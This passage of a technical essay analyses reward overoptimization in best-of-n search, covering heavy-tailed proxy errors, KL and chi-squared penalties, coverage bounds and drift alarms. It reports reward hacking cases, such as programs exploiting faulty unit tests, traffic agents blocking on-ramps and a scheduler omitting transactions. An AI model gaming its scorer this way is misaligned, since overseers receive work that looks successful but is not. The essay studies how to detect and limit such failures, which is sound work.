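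Heavy-tailed errors can also defeat selection by score. Kwa and colleagues analyse a procedure that returns a random answer whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, which is a quantilizer whose top fraction shrinks as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually returns the average true value to its level without selection. This happens because almost every answer that passes a high threshold does so through a huge error, which carries no information about true value. If the error is instead sufficiently light-tailed and the true value is unbounded, raising the threshold increases the average true value without limit.

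That favourable result requires the error to be independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is correct on average at every level of true value. The true value is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy has no error except when the true value is between −1 and 1, where the error is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The highest proxy scores nearly always come from that middle range. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true value tends to 0 as the selection threshold rises. It should tend to 1, because within the range a higher true value needs a smaller error to reach the same score. Their point still holds, because very strong selection finds answers only about one standard deviation above average, even though the errors have light tails.

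### Bounded and light-tailed scores

The standard reply is to use a bounded score. For a score between −1 and 1, Mroueh notes that Pinsker's inequality, which relates KL divergence to total variation, limits the gain in the average score to √(2·KL). At a KL divergence of 0.0024 nats, the average can rise by at most 0.07, so the heavy-tailed construction fails. Light-tailed scores also limit the gain at small divergences.

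Existing scoring models may already meet this condition. Kwa and colleagues had a small chat model write 16,000 short texts and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores looked approximately normal, though the result for random token sequences was more ambiguous. They also used an optimizer to search for high-scoring token sequences, and the best text it found had a surprisal of about 1,340 nats. Returning that text 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Selecting among ordinary answers would raise the reward far more for the same divergence. They did not search the whole space of possible texts, and light tails in the total score suggest, but do not prove, that the error also has light tails.

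Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization that light tails don't explain, because independent light-tailed error should not make the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues think the error was probably not independent, since answers with large errors may also have features that people dislike. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open models they tested.

Bounding the reward is only a partial remedy. If profits are heavy-tailed and a developer clips a trading agent's reward, the agent no longer has a reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. It also matters where the bound applies. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying a bounded function to the average score, instead of to each answer's score, encourages policies with a tiny divergence and no real improvement.

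A bounded score can also be completely wrong about a particular answer. Unit tests give every program a 0 or a 1, and a program that exploits the tests gets a 1. Pinsker's inequality stops being informative at 2 nats because the limit then covers the full range from −1 to 1. Best-of-n reaches 2 nats with about 19 samples. Bounding the score prevents a small set of answers from dominating the average through enormous scores, but the search can still choose those answers.

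### Chi-squared divergence and coverage

KL divergence penalizes large density ratios too weakly to control rare failures, because it averages the logarithm of the ratio. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, and *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses it to prove a lower bound on the true reward. The paper defines a proxy as a score with a positive correlation r to the true reward over the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing this proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's level.

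With both rewards measured in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy, the bound is

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √( (1−r²) · χ² ) ].

The proof starts by writing the standardized proxy as r times the standardized true reward plus √(1−r²) times an error with variance 1 that is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the optimized policy can raise the average error by at most √χ². Subtracting the error's largest possible contribution from the proxy gain and dividing by r gives the result.

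The table uses best-of-n to show how demanding the guarantee is. It assumes normally distributed proxy scores, for which the average gain is known, and uses Mroueh's chi-squared bound. The last column gives the correlation above which the theorem guarantees that selection doesn't reduce the true reward.

| n | Proxy gain (standard deviations) | √χ² | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
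| 16 | 1.77 | 2.69 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 22.3 | 0.99 |

These are worst-case requirements. If the proxy and the true reward were jointly normal, any positive correlation would be enough at every n. The theorem has to allow for errors that concentrate in the answers the search favours, as happens in a specification failure.

An estimate of r can miss the same problem. Suppose one answer in a million has an error of 1,000 standard deviations. These answers add as much to the error variance as all the others together. A sample of 10,000 answers has a 99% chance of containing none of them, and the estimated correlation will then be too high.

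Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on both divergences in five environments. They tested penalties on actions, which compare what two policies do in the same situation, and penalties on occupancy, which compare how often the policies reach each combination of situation and action. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five runs, with the best penalty strength for each method.

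| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic mitigation | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose monitoring (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
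| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as actions | Same as actions |

Without a penalty, every optimized policy did far worse than its base policy. In the traffic simulator, where the proxy was average speed, self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway could move freely. Chi-squared divergence did better than KL in all four environments with an occupancy penalty, but the choice between them made little difference with a penalty on actions. When the researchers compared only the situations reached, without the actions, KL had the better median in two of the four environments.

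The glucose results show that what to compare can matter more than which divergence to use. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes actions close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Measuring drift only in the text causes a similar problem in program search, because a small change in code can have large effects when the program runs.

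Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them*, analyse best-of-n with a related quantity called coverage, the average density ratio of a policy that produces good answers. This ratio is small if the base model often writes good answers. They measure the scorer's quality by its mean squared error ε² over plain samples. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error over the outputs of any search with average density ratio R̄ is at most √(R̄·ε²).

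For best-of-n, R̄ is about n/2. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the scorer is typically off by 0.01, so that ε² is 0.0001. The limit on the average error is 0.1 for best-of-200 but 1, the whole range, for best-of-20,000. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss relative to a good policy is at most the sum of two terms, one that shrinks as coverage/n, up to logarithms, and one that grows as √(n·ε²). They also construct problems where the growing loss occurs. On some problems, no method with the same access to the model and the scorer can get the loss below ¼·√(coverage·ε²), however much compute it uses.

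An error limit that held for every possible output would be much stronger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) distinguishes such a limit from a small error on tested examples, since the error could still be much larger for the policies that optimization reaches. If the proxy were within 0.01 of the true score everywhere, the answer it rates highest would have a true score at most 0.02 below the best answer's, because the proxy could overrate the chosen answer by up to 0.01 and underrate the best one by up to 0.01. No measurement on ordinary samples can establish such a limit.

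Huang and colleagues propose an alternative to best-of-n that multiplies each answer's base probability by

max{ 0, (score − λ)/β },

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1 and β controls how cautious the method is. These weights maximize the average score minus a chi-squared penalty. The software approximates them by drawing answers from the base model and accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no answer becomes more than 11 times as likely. The corresponding distribution for a KL penalty has weights proportional to e^(score/β), and with the same β it can make an answer up to about 22,000 times as likely. The chi-squared method therefore gives a limit of 11·p(A) on failures, much like a quantilizer's.

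In experiments with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on elementary school mathematics, the chi-squared method had its largest advantage over best-of-n with the weakest scorer. Best-of-8,192 reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to plain sampling, while the chi-squared method raised it by 0.9%. With the two strongest scorers, both methods raised accuracy by 12 to 13%. Huang and colleagues chose the best β for their method but fixed n for best-of-n, which favours the chi-squared method. They say that many of the differences were not statistically significant. They suggest that best-of-n may do relatively worse on tasks with more detailed evaluation, such as judging a proof as well as its final answer.

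### When competence causes the harm

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when optimizing a wrong objective leads to catastrophe. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, regardless of the actions that led to them. An agent that knows its environment chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

They define catastrophe using two baselines, an uninformed policy and an uninformed reward function, neither of which contains any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot with a randomly initialized neural network has an uninformed policy, and will probably fall over and lie there. A highly capable robot that maximizes an uninformed reward function may rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. In the settings they consider, the uninformed policy has a much better expected outcome. Performance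 is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two baselines.

Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, but a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe with virtually any fixed objective of this kind. Preventing this with a better objective would take an impractically large amount of information about the designer's preferences. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and also produces valuable outcomes.

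This supports the general idea that the danger depends on how strongly something optimizes, but it doesn't make drift from a language model a measure of that danger. Marklund and colleagues start from a policy with no knowledge, whereas a language model's ordinary outputs already contain a lot of it. A model could write a plan for running an energy grid with no search and no drift, and the plan could still be very effective at pursuing a wrong objective. A search can also drift many nats by choosing unusual wording without becoming more capable. Marklund and colleagues also observe that most known examples of reward hacking are benign, so a specification failure is not necessarily catastrophic.

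Other theoretical work on catastrophe gives no probability for it either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that catastrophic proxies exist in a wide class of settings, including some where researchers can enforce strong guarantees. Estimating the probability of catastrophe from this result would require a prior distribution over the proxies that training might produce. A prior that favours simple functions doesn't give a definite probability, because a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* also argues that neither a rising score nor an uncalibrated gap gives a probability of catastrophe. An argument for catastrophe must also explain how the system could cause large effects and why safeguards would fail.

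### Four cases

Four constructed cases show how the measures work as alarms. In each case, ordinary answers to the prompt average 100 nats of surprisal, and most fall between 72 and 128 nats.

- Cheap exploit: the base model exploits a faulty scorer in 2% of its answers, and best-of-50 returns an exploit in 64% of runs. The evolved scheduling program that left out nearly all its transactions was also an exploit that a search found early.
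- Harmless paraphrase: the software always returns the same correct program, which uses a common approach but has odd variable names. Its surprisal is 140 nats.
- Over-probable beam output: a deterministic beam search, with likelihood as its score, always returns a useless loop with a surprisal of 5 nats.
- Rare but excellent solution: the search always finds a correct approach that the base model takes once in ten million answers, and its wording varies normally.

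| Measure and alarm level | Cheap exploit | Harmless paraphrase | Over-probable beam output | Rare but excellent solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence above 10 nats | Missed (2.9) | False alarm (140) | Missed (5) | False alarm (16) |
| Largest density ratio above 22,000 | Missed (50) | False alarm (e¹⁴⁰) | Missed (148) | False alarm (10 million) |
| Surprisal above 128 nats | Missed (about 104) | False alarm (140) | Missed (5) | No alarm (about 116) |
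| Surprisal outside 72 to 128 nats | Missed | False alarm | Caught | No alarm |
| Equal-score sample count above 10,000 | Missed (50) | No alarm (about 2) | Missed (at most 148) | False alarm (10 million) |
| KL over strategies above 1 nat | Caught only if exploits have their own group (1.8) | No alarm (0.5) | Caught only if loops have their own group (5) | False alarm (16) |
| Gold score below the base model's | Caught if the judge notices the exploit | No alarm | Caught | No alarm if the judge recognizes the quality |

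Both harmless outputs have a larger KL divergence than either failure, so any alarm level low enough to catch a failure also flags the paraphrase and the excellent solution. The same is true of the largest density ratio. A two-sided surprisal test catches the loop, but it misses the exploit and flags the paraphrase.

Only the gold score can be correct in all four cases, because it measures how good the result is. The cases show which errors are possible but not how often each occurs in practice.

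### What drift measures can predict

Drift measures are more useful for limiting specification failures when the method, the scorer and the base model stay the same. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to weaker best-of-n searches, and it correctly predicted the gold scores of a much stronger search. A developer who has measured such a curve once, with a trustworthy judge, can keep n below the point where the gold score peaks in later runs without judging every output. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* describes a KL budget set in advance as the consensus recipe against overoptimization.

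The forecast is for an average over prompts. Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know where overoptimization starts for a particular prompt. A budget that is right on average can end the search too early on one task and too late on another.

A density-ratio limit does not require such a curve. Researchers can calculate it before the search runs, and it covers failures that nobody has anticipated, whereas a judge can detect only failures that appear in the outputs and that it can recognize.

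Using the limit still requires a value for p(A). To establish with 95% confidence that the base model fails less than once in a million draws, someone would have to judge about 3 million plain answers and find no failures. Best-of-1,000 could then fail in at most 0.1% of runs. Judging 3,000 outputs of best-of-1,000 and finding no failures supports the same conclusion. Both approaches take 3 million draws, but the second needs only a thousandth as many judgments. However, the 3,000 outputs provide evidence about only one scorer, while the result from plain answers holds for every scorer as long as the definition of failure stays the same.

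None of these distances measures the direction of the drift. A scorer that favours sound programs and one that favours exploits can produce the same KL divergence and the same density ratios. The theorem by Laidlaw and colleagues accounts for direction through the correlation r, but estimating r requires true scores. Without such information, a limit has to allow for the worst direction, so it is often loose.

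The limits are weakest for failures that are already likely under the base model. If 1% of its answers contain a programming shortcut that the scorer wrongly rates highly, the density-ratio limit on the failure rate of best-of-100 is 100%, and the actual rate can be 63% even though the drift is only 3.6 nats.

Replacing the base model can create the same problem gradually. Suppose a developer trains a model to imitate best-of-16, makes it the new base model, and does this five times in a row. Each round has a divergence of at most 1.84 nats and a density ratio of at most 16 relative to the latest base model. But the ratio relative to the original model can exceed a million, so a failure that began at one in a million may have become common even though no round showed a large drift.
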